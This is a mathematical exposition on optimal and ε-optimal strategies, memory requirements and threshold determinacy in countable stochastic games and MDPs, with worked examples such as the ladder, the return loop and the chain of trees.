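- At a Minimizer state, fix δ > 0. For each successor u there is an index from which vₙ(u) stays within δ of w(u). There are finitely many successors, so one index works for all of them, and from there on the minimum of vₙ is within δ of the minimum of w.

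Only the argument for Minimizer's states needs finite branching. If she has infinitely many successors, she may be able to delay arrival for as long as she likes, even when it is certain, and then no n works. In 2024, Kiefer and colleagues proved the same convergence for concurrent games in which Minimizer has finitely many actions at each state and Maximizer may have infinitely many.

On the ladder, leaving at rung i takes i + 1 steps from the start, counting the chance move, so the best strategy for n steps is to leave at rung n − 1. As n grows, the n-step values tend to 1, but the strategies that attain them tend to climbing forever, which is worth 0. So the limit of the best n-step strategies need not be good.

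An n-step strategy may also have to track how many steps are left, because the best move at a state can depend on that number. Maximizer can avoid this if the starting state is fixed. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2022) sketch the argument in *Stochastic Reachability Games on Countably Infinite Graphs* and credit the result to Kučera. For some n, vₙ is within ε of the value at the start. With finite branching, the token can visit only finitely many states in n steps. Restricting the game to those states, and counting any move out of them as a loss for Maximizer, gives a finite game. Its value at the start is at least vₙ, because the n-step strategy never has to leave those states. By Condon's theorem, Maximizer has an optimal MD strategy in the finite game. The same strategy guarantees at least as much in the full game, whatever he does at the other states.

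The longer paper by Kiefer and colleagues extends the argument to chance states with infinitely many successors by discarding successors whose total probability is small. It also handles any finite set of starting states by adding a new chance state that leads to each of them with equal probability. A strategy that is close enough to optimal from the new state is ε-optimal from all of them.

With infinitely many starting states, each start may need its own finite piece of the game. On the ladder, one MD strategy is still enough. If Maximizer climbs at every rung below N and leaves at every rung from N onwards, he comes within 2^(−N) of the value from every rung. Ornstein proved in 1969 that Maximizer has a uniformly ε-optimal MD strategy in every countable MDP, but this is false for two-player games. Ornstein also showed that if an MDP has an optimal strategy, it has an MD one. This gives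 a shorter proof that the ladder has no optimal strategy, since an MD strategy either leaves at some rung or never leaves, and neither is optimal.

### When Maximizer has an optimal strategy

Brožek gives a condition under which Maximizer has an optimal strategy from every state. The condition is that, for each ε > 0, only finitely many different values among the states are at least ε. The game can have infinitely many states and infinite branching, but its values can accumulate only at 0. The ladder violates this condition because the states just after an exit have the values 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, which accumulate at 1. The example of the gambler who wants to go broke also violates it, because the values there accumulate at 1/2.

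The condition works because it leaves gaps between the values. Suppose Maximizer is the only player, and fix ε > 0. Then there is some δ > 0 such that any move that lowers the value from a state of value at least ε lowers it by at least δ. A strategy within η of optimal loses at most η of value on average, so it makes such a move with probability at most η/δ.

Maximizer can avoid value-lowering moves by following the original strategy until it is about to make one, then playing only value-preserving moves for the rest of the play. He always has such a move, because the gaps ensure that the supremum of his successors' values is a maximum. Switching at states of value at least ε loses at most η/δ in total, and switching at the other states loses at most ε, because their values are below ε. By choosing ε small and then η much smaller than δ, he can make the total loss as small as he likes, so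 he can come arbitrarily close to the value without ever lowering it.

From this he can build an optimal strategy in stages. Starting from s, he uses value-preserving moves that reach the target with probability at least v(s)/2 within some fixed number of steps. If he has not reached it by then, he does the same from his current state. Value-preserving moves keep the expected value constant, so each stage at least halves the expected value from plays that have not yet reached the target. After m stages he has reached the target with probability at least (1 − 2^(−m))·v(s), and in the limit with probability v(s). On the ladder, even the first stage is impossible because value-preserving moves never reach the target.

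Brožek extends the proof to two players. If Minimizer makes a move that raises the value, Maximizer switches to a strategy that secures at least half of the increase. Games that satisfy the condition are also strongly determined, even though Minimizer may have no optimal strategy when branching is infinite.

The condition is not necessary, since a Markov chain has only one strategy, which is trivially optimal, and its values can accumulate anywhere. But the condition covers some useful cases, including some one-counter games where Maximizer wants the counter to reach 0. In these games, the values for a given control state never rise as the counter grows. If they tend to 0 or to 1 for every control state, the condition holds, because values that never rise and tend to 1 must all equal 1. For example, a gambler who wants to go bankrupt and repeatedly chooses from a finite list of bets has an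 optimal strategy. Unlike the gambler in the earlier example, he cannot settle.

### Simultaneous moves

In the snowball game of the first section, also known as Hide-or-Run, Maximizer lacks an optimal strategy for much the same reason as on the ladder, although the game is finite. He gets home if he runs while Minimizer waits or hides while she throws. In a single round, we count still being behind the bush as 1, the value of the game from there. Hiding then gives him 1 whatever she does, but if he runs with probability p, her throw reduces this to 1 − p. Hiding with certainty is therefore his only locally optimal choice, but it guarantees him nothing if he repeats it forever. The same is true of climbing on the ladder.

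The n-step values follow the same pattern as on the ladder. Suppose that Maximizer must get home within n rounds, and let w be the value with n − 1 rounds. If he runs with probability p in the first round, he gets p + (1 − p)·w when Minimizer waits and 1 − p when she throws. His best p makes these equal, which gives p = (1 − w)/(2 − w) and a value of 1/(2 − w). The value with no rounds left is 0, so the values for n = 1, 2, 3 are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and in general the value is n/(n + 1). With n rounds left, he should run with probability 1/(n + 1). He has an optimal strategy for every deadline, but as n grows his probability of running in the first round tends to 0, which gives Minimizer less and less reason to throw.

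Maximizer can lack an optimal strategy even with finitely many states, because he has to randomize. He chooses a probability p from the interval [0, 1] rather than one of finitely many MD strategies. Running with probability p in every round guarantees him 1 − p if p is positive, but 0 if p is 0. A continuous function would have a maximum on this interval, but this guarantee has none because it approaches 1 as p tends to 0 and then drops to 0 at p = 0. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) traces the failure to this limit, at which Minimizer can keep the game returning to the same state forever.

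They also show that in a finite concurrent game, for every ε > 0, Maximizer has one memoryless strategy that is optimal from every state where he has any optimal strategy, and ε-optimal from the rest. If the probabilities are rational, an algorithm can identify the states from which he has an optimal strategy. Minimizer always has an optimal memoryless strategy.

Bordais and colleagues treat the choices at each state as a table, with a row for each of Maximizer's actions and a column for each of Minimizer's. They characterize the tables that are harmless, in the sense that Maximizer has an optimal strategy in every finite game built only from such tables. The snowball game's table is not harmless. Every table with a single row or column is harmless, and turn-based games contain only tables of this kind, which gives another proof that Maximizer has optimal strategies in finite turn-based games.

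## A minimizing player who must remember how often play has returned

Minimizer never needs memory in a reachability game if she has finitely many choices at each of her states, because, as the first section showed, she plays optimally from every starting state by always moving to a successor of least value. With infinitely many choices there may be no such successor. She may then have no optimal strategy, but this alone does not force her to use memory. Suppose she moves only once and can take any option i = 1, 2, 3, .... Option i leads to the target with probability 2^(−i), and otherwise to a safe state that the token never leaves. The value is 0 and no option attains it, but option 20 keeps the risk below one in a million. She starts to need memory when the token can come back and she has to choose again.

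### The return loop

Let s be a Minimizer state with the same options, except that the token returns to s whenever it misses the target. Maximizer owns no states, so this is an MDP with Minimizer as the only player. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues use this MDP in *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* to prove that ε-optimal strategies for safety can require infinite memory.

The value of s is still 0. On successive visits to s, Minimizer can take options k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and so on. The probability that the token ever hits the target is then at most

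2^(−(k+1)) + 2^(−(k+2)) + 2^(−(k+3)) + ... = 2^(−k),

and she can make k as large as she likes. She cannot bring the probability down to 0, because her first choice already carries a positive risk.

This plan requires her to know how often the token has returned, and that number has no upper limit. Suppose instead that her memory has only finitely many settings. She may choose her option at random and also update her memory at random. If the memory is in setting m when the token is at s, she takes option i with some probability p(m, i), so the token hits the target on this round with probability

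r(m) = p(m, 1)/2 + p(m, 2)/4 + p(m, 3)/8 + ...

Every option has a positive risk, and r(m) is an average of these risks, so it is positive too. There are finitely many settings, so the numbers r(m) have a smallest value r > 0. Each visit to s then carries a risk of at least r, whatever happened before. The token avoids the target through n visits with probability at most (1 − r)^n, which tends to 0, so it hits the target with probability 1.

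If the minimizing player has only finite memory, the token therefore eventually hits the target with probability 1, although the value is 0. If she always takes option 20, for example, the token has an even chance of hitting the target within about 727,000 visits. Randomizing does not help. If she takes option i with probability 2^(−i) on every visit, the risk per visit is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. With a larger finite memory, she could count the first thousand visits and take a safer option each time, but she would then have to reuse her memory states, and the risk per visit would stop falling.

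The proof uses finiteness only to find the smallest risk r. The finite argument broke down at a similar point in gambler's ruin, because infinitely many positive numbers can have infimum 0. That was a property of the chain itself, but here Minimizer causes it by using infinitely many memory settings.

### How fast the risk must fall

If the risk on the nth visit is a(n), the token never hits the target with probability

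(1 − a(1)) × (1 − a(2)) × (1 − a(3)) × ...

Since 1 − a ≤ e^(−a), this product is 0 if the risks add up to infinity. If every risk is below 1 and their sum is finite, the product is positive, because the risks from some visit onward add up to less than 1/2. The token survives all of those visits with probability at least 1/2, and it survives the finitely many earlier ones with positive probability.

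Minimizer therefore needs risks with a finite sum. The second plan in this table fails even though its risks tend to 0.

| Options on successive visits | Sum of the risks | Probability of never hitting the target |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20, ... | infinite | 0 |
| Option 1 twice, option 2 four times, option i 2^i times | infinite | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, ... | 1 | 0.289 |
| 4, 5, 6, ... | 1/8 | 0.880 |
| 11, 12, 13, ... | 1/1,024 | 0.999 |

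In the second plan, the risks over all the visits where she uses a given option add up to 1, so the token survives those visits with probability at most 1/e. She could take each option twice, or even option i on i visits in a row, because the total risk would still be finite.

The gambler in the second section could survive for the same reason, but his risk fell because he grew richer. In the return loop, the token always comes back to the same state, so Minimizer can tell one visit from another only by memory.

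### A clock is enough to come within ε

The token returns to s every second step, so Minimizer can work out the number of visits from the step number. She can also rely on the step number in any countable turn-based game. In the proof by Brázdil and colleagues that every state has a value, described in the first section, she chooses a move at step n that raises the value by at most ε/2^n. Her choice depends only on the state and the step number, so this is a deterministic Markov strategy, and it is ε-optimal from every starting state.

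If the game graph has no cycles, Minimizer does not even need the clock. Kiefer and colleagues prove in their paper on reachability games that she has a uniformly ε-optimal MD strategy in such games. She gets an allowance for each state instead of each step. With the states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, she may lose at most ε/2^j of value when she moves from state j. The token visits each state at most once, so her total loss is again at most ε. In the return loop she would use the allowance for s repeatedly.

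Any game becomes acyclic if we include the clock reading in the state, because "s at step 4" and "s at step 6" are then different states. An MD strategy in the new game is a Markov strategy in the old one. Kiefer and colleagues use this construction to derive the result about clocks, and it also makes it possible to study other objectives on acyclic graphs first.

### When an optimal strategy exists

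Minimizer has no optimal strategy in the return loop, but in some other infinitely branching games she has one and needs infinite memory to play optimally. Kučera's chapter *Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2011) contains a result of this kind, and Kiefer and colleagues strengthen it with a game in which a clock does not help her.

Maximizer moves first and chooses a number i ≥ 1. The token then goes to the target with probability 1/2 − 2^(−i), and otherwise to a state u, where Minimizer chooses a number j. From u, the token goes to the target with probability 2^(−j), and otherwise to a safe state that it never leaves.

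The value of u is 0, since she can name a number as large as she likes. The value at the start is therefore the supremum of 1/2 − 2^(−i), which is 1/2. If Minimizer answers i with the same number, j = i, the token reaches the target with probability

(1/2 − 2^(−i)) + (1/2 + 2^(−i))·2^(−i) = 1/2 − 2^(−(i+1)) + 2^(−2i),

which is at most 1/2 for every i ≥ 1. For i = 3 it is about 0.453. Copying Maximizer's number is thus an optimal strategy from the start.

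Minimizer has no optimal strategy when play starts at u, because every number j leaves a positive risk. She can play optimally from the start because Maximizer gives up 2^(−i) of value when he names i, and she can keep her risk small enough compared with this loss, provided she remembers how large it was.

With finite memory, each setting at u again gives a positive probability of hitting the target. Let y be the smallest of these probabilities. Maximizer can name an i with 2^(−i) < y/2, and the token then reaches the target with probability at least

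(1/2 − 2^(−i)) + (1/2 + 2^(−i))·y > 1/2.

A clock does not help Minimizer, because the token reaches u at the same time whichever number Maximizer named. Hiding the memory from Maximizer does not help either, since he makes no further moves. Maximizer's optimal strategies for reachability can also require infinite memory, for a similar reason.

### Visiting a state infinitely often

The return loop also gives a game in which the player wants the token to come back. Maximizer now controls s, the old target becomes a losing sink, and his objective is to visit s infinitely often, which is a Büchi objective. A play achieves it exactly when the token never falls into the sink, so all the earlier calculations carry over. The state s has value 1, every finite-memory strategy achieves the objective with probability 0, and with a clock he can achieve it with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k) for any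 k.

For the Büchi objective, the example also works with finite branching. We replace the infinitely many options at s with a ladder, on which Maximizer climbs to rung i and leaves there with risk 2^(−i). In the safety game this change would destroy the example, since Minimizer could climb forever and never risk hitting the target. In the Büchi game climbing forever loses, because the token never returns to s. A clock is still enough, because Maximizer can fix the lengths of all his trips up the ladder in advance. Kiefer and colleagues present this version for completeness. Krčál's 2009 master's thesis, *Determinacy and Optimal Strategies in Stochastic Games*, is an earlier source for the need for infinite memory.

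Kiefer and colleagues prove in the same paper that if an MDP with a Büchi objective has an optimal strategy from some state, it has an MD one. Coming within ε of the value can therefore take more memory than attaining it. A player with an optimal strategy never has to make a move that lowers the value. A player without one may have to make such moves infinitely often, and he needs memory to keep the total loss in value small. Threshold determinacy, which Kiefer and colleagues studied for Büchi games in 2017, is a separate question from how much memory a player needs.

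The co-Büchi objective allows only finitely many visits to the states to avoid. A player with this objective can sometimes win with probability 1 using infinite memory, but lose with probability 1 using any finite memory. This happens in a variant of the return loop where the token goes back to s after it hits the target, and the player tries to hit the target only finitely often. With finite memory, the risk per visit to s has a positive minimum, so the token hits the target infinitely often with probability 1. If the player instead takes option n on the nth visit, the expected number of hits is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so the token hits the target only finitely often with probability 1.

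This example needs infinite branching, because every finitely branching MDP with a co-Büchi objective has uniformly ε-optimal MD strategies. Kiefer and colleagues construct these strategies by splitting the task into a reachability objective followed by a safety objective. The player first tries to reach a state from which he can avoid the bad states forever with probability close to 1, and then he avoids them. If the branching is finite, MD strategies suffice for both parts. A Büchi objective cannot be split in this way, because the player must visit the goal infinitely often.

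### Hill's question

In the return loop, the player needed no memory beyond a clock. In 1979 T. P. Hill asked whether every countable MDP with a Büchi objective has ε-optimal Markov strategies, which use only a clock and the current state. He proved that it does if the player controls only finitely many states, even with infinitely many options at those states. He raised the general question again in 1999.

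In one of Hill's own examples, the player may have to balance the risk of losing against the chance of visiting the goal. Maximizer owns one state and can again take any option i. With option i, the token visits a goal state with probability 2^(−i), falls into a losing sink with probability 3^(−i), and otherwise returns directly to Maximizer's state. It also returns there after each visit to the goal. Maximizer wants to visit the goal infinitely often.

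If he takes each option once, he expects only 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 visit to the goal, so with probability 1 he visits it finitely often and loses. If he stays with one option forever, he falls into the sink. He can instead take option i for 2^i rounds in a row before moving on to option i + 1. During those rounds he expects one visit to the goal, and his risk of falling into the sink is at most 2^i·3^(−i) = (2/3)^i. The expected visits add up to infinity, but the risks have a finite sum. If he starts with option 10, the total risk is about 0.05 at most. He can follow such a plan with a clock, by setting aside a long enough stretch of time for each option.

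Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues showed in *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019) that the answer to Hill's question is no. The same four researchers gave a full proof in a journal article, *No good Markov strategies for Büchi objectives in countable MDPs* (2026). In their MDP, the start state has value 1 and each state has at most two successors, but every Markov strategy achieves the Büchi objective with probability 0.

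### A chain of growing trees

The MDP is a chain of trees T(1), T(2), …, where T(n) has height n. When the token reaches T(n), it enters the tree with probability 1/n and otherwise skips it. Either way, it then moves on to T(n+1). Maximizer wants to visit infinitely many green states, which lie at the bottom of the trees, but to reach them he must pass through red states, where he may lose.

The token goes through the two halves of a tree one after the other. In each half, Maximizer receives an offer with probability 0.7. If he receives none or declines, the half ends. If he accepts, the token passes through a red state and then through a tree built the same way but one level smaller. A tree of height 0 is a single green state. At every red state inside T(n), including those in its smaller trees, he loses the whole game with probability 1/(n² + 1).

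He takes no risk by declining every offer, but then he never visits a green state. If he accepts every offer, he visits far more green and red states than he needs. Ignoring losses, each tree leads on average to 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 trees one level down, so in T(n) he visits an average of 1.4^n green states and 1.4 + 1.4² + ... + 1.4^n red ones. For T(20), that is about 840 green states and 2,900 red ones. The risk of losing at each red state is 1/401, which adds up to about seven expected losses. He would visit infinitely many green states if he could survive, but he loses with probability 1.

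Visiting one green state per tree is enough, provided Maximizer does so in infinitely many trees. He can therefore accept every offer until he visits a green state, then decline every offer until he leaves the tree. He needs one bit of memory to record whether he has visited a green state in the current tree.

If we still ignore the losses, he visits a green state in each tree he enters with probability at least 1 − (3/7)², or about 0.82. Here (3/7)² is the smaller solution of u = (0.7u + 0.3)², which holds because a very tall tree yields no green state exactly when both of its halves fail. He therefore enters T(n) and visits a green state there with probability at least about 0.82/n. These probabilities add up to infinity and the trees are independent, so with probability 1 he visits green states in infinitely many trees.

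His risk is now much smaller. He accepts an offer in the first half with probability 0.7. He still wants one in the second half only if the first half has failed, which happens with probability at most 3/7, so he accepts one there with probability at most 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. On average he therefore accepts at most one offer at each level of a tree. So he passes at most n red states in T(n) on average, whereas the number grows exponentially with n if he accepts every offer. In T(20) he passes at most 20 on average instead of 2,900, and his risk falls to at most 0.05.

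Since he enters T(n) with probability only 1/n, his risk of losing there is at most

(1/n) × n × 1/(n² + 1) < 1/n².

These numbers have a finite sum. He can keep his total risk below 1/k by declining every offer in the first k trees, and he still visits infinitely many green states if he survives. The value at the start is therefore 1.

### Why he cannot do without the bit

Suppose Maximizer can randomize but has no memory. When he receives an offer in the second half of a tree, he may or may not have visited a green state in the first half. Both histories lead to the same state, so he must accept with the same probability after either one. If he accepts often, he takes many needless risks when he has already visited a green state, but if he accepts rarely, he often leaves the tree without having visited one.

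The theory of branching processes suggests how much worse he does without the bit. Suppose that each accepted offer leads on average to one more at the next level. The probability that this chain of offers lasts for n levels is of order 1/n. When it lasts that long, it has usually produced many side branches, and the total number of red states is of order n². Accepting more often makes the number of red states grow exponentially, while accepting less often makes success exponentially rare. With the bit, he passes at most n red states on average and still succeeds with a fixed positive probability.

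Kiefer and colleagues turn this into a precise inequality for every memoryless strategy, including those that accept with different probabilities at different states. Let t be the probability that Maximizer visits at least one green state in T(n) without losing, given that he enters it, and let d be the probability that he loses there. They prove that

1 − d ≤ (1 − 1/(n² + 1))^(t·n²/30).

The right-hand side is his probability of surviving exactly t·n²/30 red states, so he does no better than if he had to pass that many. The proof uses induction on the height of the smaller trees inside T(n). For a smaller tree of height k, the exponent is (t + t²/2)·k²/30, where t now refers to that tree. The term t²/2 compensates for the plays in which both halves succeed, which would otherwise be counted twice. After several estimates, the induction step follows from the fact that squares are nonnegative.

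Since (1 − 1/(n² + 1))^(n²) is at most e^(−1/2), the inequality gives d ≥ t/120. So in every tree, the probability of losing is at least a fixed fraction of the probability of success. If t(n) and d(n) are the values of t and d in T(n), then Maximizer survives all the trees with positive probability only if the sum of d(n)/n is finite. The sum of t(n)/n is at most 120 times as large, so it is then finite too, and with probability 1 he succeeds in only finitely many trees. So he achieves the objective with probability 0.

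In the MDP as described, the token can reach the same state by paths of different lengths, so Maximizer might learn something about the past from the time. Kiefer and colleagues remove this information by lengthening the shorter paths with extra states at which nothing happens, until all paths from the start to a given state have the same length. The state then determines the time, so Markov strategies have no advantage over memoryless ones.

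Therefore, neither a clock alone nor finite memory alone is enough in general. A fair coin toss at the start can decide whether Maximizer plays the return loop or the chain of trees. The combined MDP has value 1, but Maximizer achieves at most 1/2 with finite memory, because he fails in the loop, and at most 1/2 with only a clock, because he fails in the trees.

Kiefer and colleagues give a variant of the chain in which an unlucky outcome at a red state no longer makes Maximizer lose at once, but he must have only finitely many of them. This is a parity objective with three priorities. Maximizer wins with probability 1 using the one-bit strategy, because the expected number of unlucky outcomes is finite. With a Markov strategy he wins with probability 0, since visiting green states infinitely often then leads to infinitely many unlucky outcomes.

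### A clock and one bit

The 2019 paper proves that a clock and one bit of memory are always enough for MDPs with a Büchi objective. It also compares the kinds of strategy that guarantee ε-optimality in different classes of MDPs.

| Class of MDPs | MD | One bit | Finite memory | Clock | Clock and one bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Finitely many Maximizer states | no | no | no | yes | yes |
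| Acyclic | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| All countable MDPs | no | no | no | no | yes |

The proof starts with acyclic MDPs and uses the bit much as in the chain of trees. Maximizer divides the states into regions according to their distance from the start. In each region he wants to visit the goal set once, and he accepts some loss of value to do so. These losses shrink from region to region, so that they total at most ε. If he stayed in a region after visiting the goal set, he might keep losing value at that region's rate, so he uses the bit to record that he has made his visit and should head for the next region.

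If the graph has finite branching and no cycles, the token must eventually leave every finite set of states. Maximizer can choose regions so large that the token is unlikely to return to a much earlier one, where he would misread the bit. He also reverses the bit's meaning from one region to the next, so he doesn't have to reset it at the border. Ladders can turn infinite branching into finite branching. In an MDP with cycles, Maximizer needs the clock only to make the graph acyclic, which he does by writing the clock into the states.

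Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues extended the result to two players in *Strategy Complexity of Büchi Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2024). Maximizer again needs only a clock and one bit, even if both players move at once and Minimizer can see the bit. A single such strategy is ε-optimal from every starting state, and it can be deterministic if the players take turns. The earlier proof does not carry over directly. Maximizer can no longer plan when he will visit the goal set or leave a region for good, because both may depend on Minimizer's moves. The new proof therefore builds his strategy state by state instead of region by region.

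This result was new even for finite concurrent games, where Maximizer can face the same problem as in the return loop. Suppose that in the snowball game he has to go out again each time he gets home, and wants to get home infinitely often. If he runs with the same probability p in every round, Minimizer can throw in every round, so each attempt to get home carries a risk of p. He has to lower p from one trip to the next so that the risks have a finite sum, and he cannot do this with finite memory. The Bad Match, another finite concurrent game, has value 1, but neither finite memory nor a clock alone guarantees him any positive probability of success. In that game Minimizer has to adapt to Maximizer's strategy to keep his probability of success low, whereas in the chain of trees Maximizer fails even without an opponent.

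The result extends to two players only if Minimizer has finitely many choices at each state. If she has infinitely many, a clock and one bit may not be enough for Maximizer, even for reachability objectives.

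## A game in which neither player can secure the threshold

In some countable games, there is a threshold that Maximizer has no strategy to secure and Minimizer has no strategy to prevent. As the first section showed, this can happen only if the threshold equals the value v, since ε-optimal strategies settle every other threshold. When the threshold is v, Maximizer wins for "at least v" if he has an optimal strategy, and Minimizer wins for "more than v" if she has one. For Maximizer to win for "more than v", or Minimizer for "at least v", the player needs a strategy that does strictly better than v against every reply.

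*Beyond Optimality* (Asadi, Brice and Henzinger, 2026) calls such a strategy hyperoptimal. If one player has a hyperoptimal strategy, the other cannot have an optimal one. So "at least v" has no winner exactly when Maximizer lacks an optimal strategy and Minimizer lacks a hyperoptimal one, and for "more than v" the roles are reversed. On the ladder, for example, Maximizer has no optimal strategy, but "at least 1" still has a winner because Minimizer's only strategy is hyperoptimal.

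In the 2009 conference version of their paper on pushdown games, Brázdil and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether, in general, one of the players can always secure a threshold equal to the value. The full version contains a reachability game in which neither player can secure such a threshold.

### A coin toss between two infinite choices

The game of Brázdil and colleagues begins with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the token goes to a state where Maximizer chooses a positive integer i. If it lands tails, the token goes to a state where Minimizer chooses a positive integer j. We can let the token then reach the target with probability 1 − 2^(−i) after heads and 2^(−j) after tails. Otherwise, it moves to a state it never leaves, and Maximizer loses.

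Maximizer's state has value 1 and Minimizer's has value 0, but no number attains either value. The start has value 1/2. If Maximizer plans to name i and Minimizer plans to name j, the token reaches the target with probability

(1 − 2^(−i))/2 + 2^(−j)/2 = 1/2 − 2^(−(i+1)) + 2^(−(j+1)).

| | j = 1 | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.281 |
| i = 2 | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.406 |
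| i = 3 | 0.688 | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.469 |
| i = 4 | 0.719 | 0.594 | 0.531 | 0.500 |

The probability is above 1/2 if Maximizer's number is larger and below 1/2 if Minimizer's is. The entries in every row therefore eventually fall below 1/2 to the right, and the entries in every column eventually rise above 1/2 further down. The game in the first section, where both players name a number at once and the larger number wins outright, has no value. This game has a value because the advantage of naming the larger number shrinks as the numbers grow, but each player still wants to name the larger number.

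The players may also randomize. Suppose that, after heads, Maximizer's strategy reaches the target with probability 1 − ε. Then ε is an average of the numbers 2^(−i), so it is positive. Once his strategy is fixed, Minimizer can name a number that carries a risk of at most ε/2, and the token reaches the target with probability at most

(1 − ε)/2 + (ε/2)/2 = 1/2 − ε/4.

If he always names 7, for example, she can name 8, which gives about 0.498.

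Now fix Minimizer's strategy instead, and let δ be the probability that it lets the token reach the target after tails. This is an average of the numbers 2^(−j), so it is positive too. Maximizer can name a number that falls short of 1 by at most δ/2, and the token then reaches the target with probability at least

(1 − δ/2)/2 + δ/2 = 1/2 + δ/4.

If she always names 8, he can name 9, which gives about 0.501.

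So every Maximizer strategy gives less than 1/2 against some Minimizer reply, and every Minimizer strategy gives more than 1/2 against some Maximizer reply. Neither player therefore has a winning strategy for "at least 1/2" or for "more than 1/2".

In the previous section, Minimizer had an optimal strategy in a similar game because she could copy the number Maximizer had just named. Here only one player names a number in any play, so neither can respond to the other's choice.

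The game needs both infinite choices. If tails led straight to a losing state for Maximizer, all his strategies would reach the target with probability less than 1/2, and Minimizer would win both versions of the threshold without making a move. If heads led straight to the target, the probability of reaching it would be more than 1/2 whatever strategy Minimizer used, and Maximizer would win both versions.

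### Other thresholds

The same failure occurs at any threshold c strictly between 0 and 1 if the coin lands heads with probability c, which gives the start value c. If Maximizer's strategy falls short by ε after heads, he loses cε overall. Minimizer beats this strategy if she keeps her risk after tails below cε/(1 − c), because that risk then contributes less than cε overall.

With a fair coin, any risk below ε is small enough, but with other coins even ε/2 may be too large. If c = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, a risk of ε/2 gives 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.1035, which is above the threshold of 0.1. Minimizer's risk has to be below about 0.0011. If she names 10, her risk is about 0.00098 and the total is about 0.0999. Similarly, Maximizer beats a strategy with risk δ by falling short by less than (1 − c)δ/c. Each player can always meet the required bound by naming a large enough number.

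At c = 0 or c = 1, the coin always lands the same way and only one player ever chooses, so this construction does not apply. These two thresholds always have a winner.

### Minimizer needs infinitely many choices

A ladder can replace Maximizer's infinite choice, giving each of his states two successors. To choose i, he climbs to rung i and leaves there. The only new option is to climb forever, which never reaches the target, so the proof is unchanged.

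We cannot do the same for Minimizer. If she had a ladder where leaving at rung j carried a risk of 2^(−j), she could climb forever and avoid the target with certainty. The token would then reach the target with probability (1 − ε)/2, which is below 1/2 whatever strategy Maximizer uses. She would therefore have a hyperoptimal strategy and win both versions of the threshold.

Brázdil and colleagues prove that in every finitely branching reachability game, one of the players wins for each state and threshold. Maximizer wins at thresholds below the value, and Minimizer wins at thresholds above it (the opening lines of the printed proof swap these two cases). Minimizer also wins for "more than v(s)", because finite branching gives her an optimal MD strategy, and Maximizer trivially wins for "at least 0". The remaining case is "at least v(s)" at a state s of positive value, where they must show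 that if Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy, then Maximizer has an optimal one.

### Good states and optimal edges

A state is good if Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy from it. The target and the rungs of Maximizer's ladder all have value 1, but of these only the target is good. Kiefer and colleagues show why this distinction matters with a small example in their 2017 paper. Minimizer controls a state from which she can move to the target or to the bottom of Maximizer's ladder. Both moves are optimal because they preserve the value 1, but only the move to the ladder wins for her at the threshold "at least 1", since Maximizer then has to give up some probability.

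Call an edge optimal if it preserves the value or if it leaves a chance state. With finite branching, each player has at least one optimal edge at every state of his or her own. Good states are connected as follows:

- From a good state of Maximizer's, at least one optimal edge leads to a good state. Otherwise each of his moves would lead to a state of lower value or to a state where Minimizer has a hyperoptimal strategy. She could then hold him strictly below the value whatever he did.
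- From a good state of Minimizer's, every optimal edge leads to a good state. Otherwise she could preserve the value while moving to a state where she has a hyperoptimal strategy.
- From a good chance state, every edge leads to a good state. Otherwise Minimizer could play a hyperoptimal strategy at a successor that is not good and play optimally at all the others.

We can therefore delete all other states and edges, and play never gets stuck in the remaining game. We need to delete the states that are not good because, if we removed only Maximizer's value-lowering moves, he could only climb forever on the ladder, and the ladder's value would drop from 1 to 0.

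All values in the smaller game are the same as before. They cannot rise, because Minimizer's optimal MD strategy uses only optimal edges and is still available to her. Suppose the value of some state u had fallen. Then, in the original game, Minimizer could start from u with an optimal strategy for the smaller game and keep to it until Maximizer made a deleted move. Such a move leads to a state that has a lower value or is not good, so she could switch to a strategy that holds him strictly below the value of the state he had just left.

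If Maximizer never made a deleted move, he would reach the target with at most the reduced probability. If he made one with positive probability, he would lose some of the original value, and Minimizer's moves would never restore it. Either way, he would reach the target with probability less than v(u). Minimizer would then have a hyperoptimal strategy from u, which is impossible because u is good.

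### Playing in stages and punishing the first mistake

Maximizer can now attain the value in the smaller game by playing in stages, much as he does under Brožek's condition in the third section. With finite branching, each state u has a number n(u) such that he can reach the target from u within n(u) steps with probability greater than v(u)/2. After a fixed number of steps, the token can be in only finitely many states, so he can fix the length of the next stage at the largest n(u) among them.

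Again, each stage at least halves the expected value from plays that have not yet reached the target. If v(s) = 0.8, he reaches the target with probability at least 0.4 by the end of the first stage, 0.6 by the end of the second and 0.7 by the end of the third. In the limit he reaches it with probability 0.8.

In the original game, Minimizer can leave the smaller game only by a move that raises the value, because all her optimal edges from good states lead to good states. The first time she makes such a move, Maximizer stops playing in stages and switches to a strategy that secures the old value plus at least half of the increase. For example, if her move raises the value from 0.5 to 0.6, he secures at least 0.55. Leaving the smaller game therefore never helps her, and Maximizer reaches the target with probability at least v(s) against every strategy, which completes the proof.

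The proof uses finite branching twice, once to give Minimizer an optimal strategy and once to bound the time Maximizer needs. Without finite branching, the time bound can fail. In an example from the 2022 paper by Kiefer and colleagues, Minimizer chooses a number i, and the token then takes i steps to the target with no further choices.

The argument about chance states already fails in the game with the coin toss. The start is good because Minimizer has no hyperoptimal strategy from it, but Maximizer's state after heads is not good because he can never attain its value of 1. With finite branching this would be a contradiction, because Minimizer could profit from his shortfall after heads and play optimally after tails. Here she has no optimal strategy after tails, so she has to accept some fixed risk there, and he can make his shortfall smaller than that risk.

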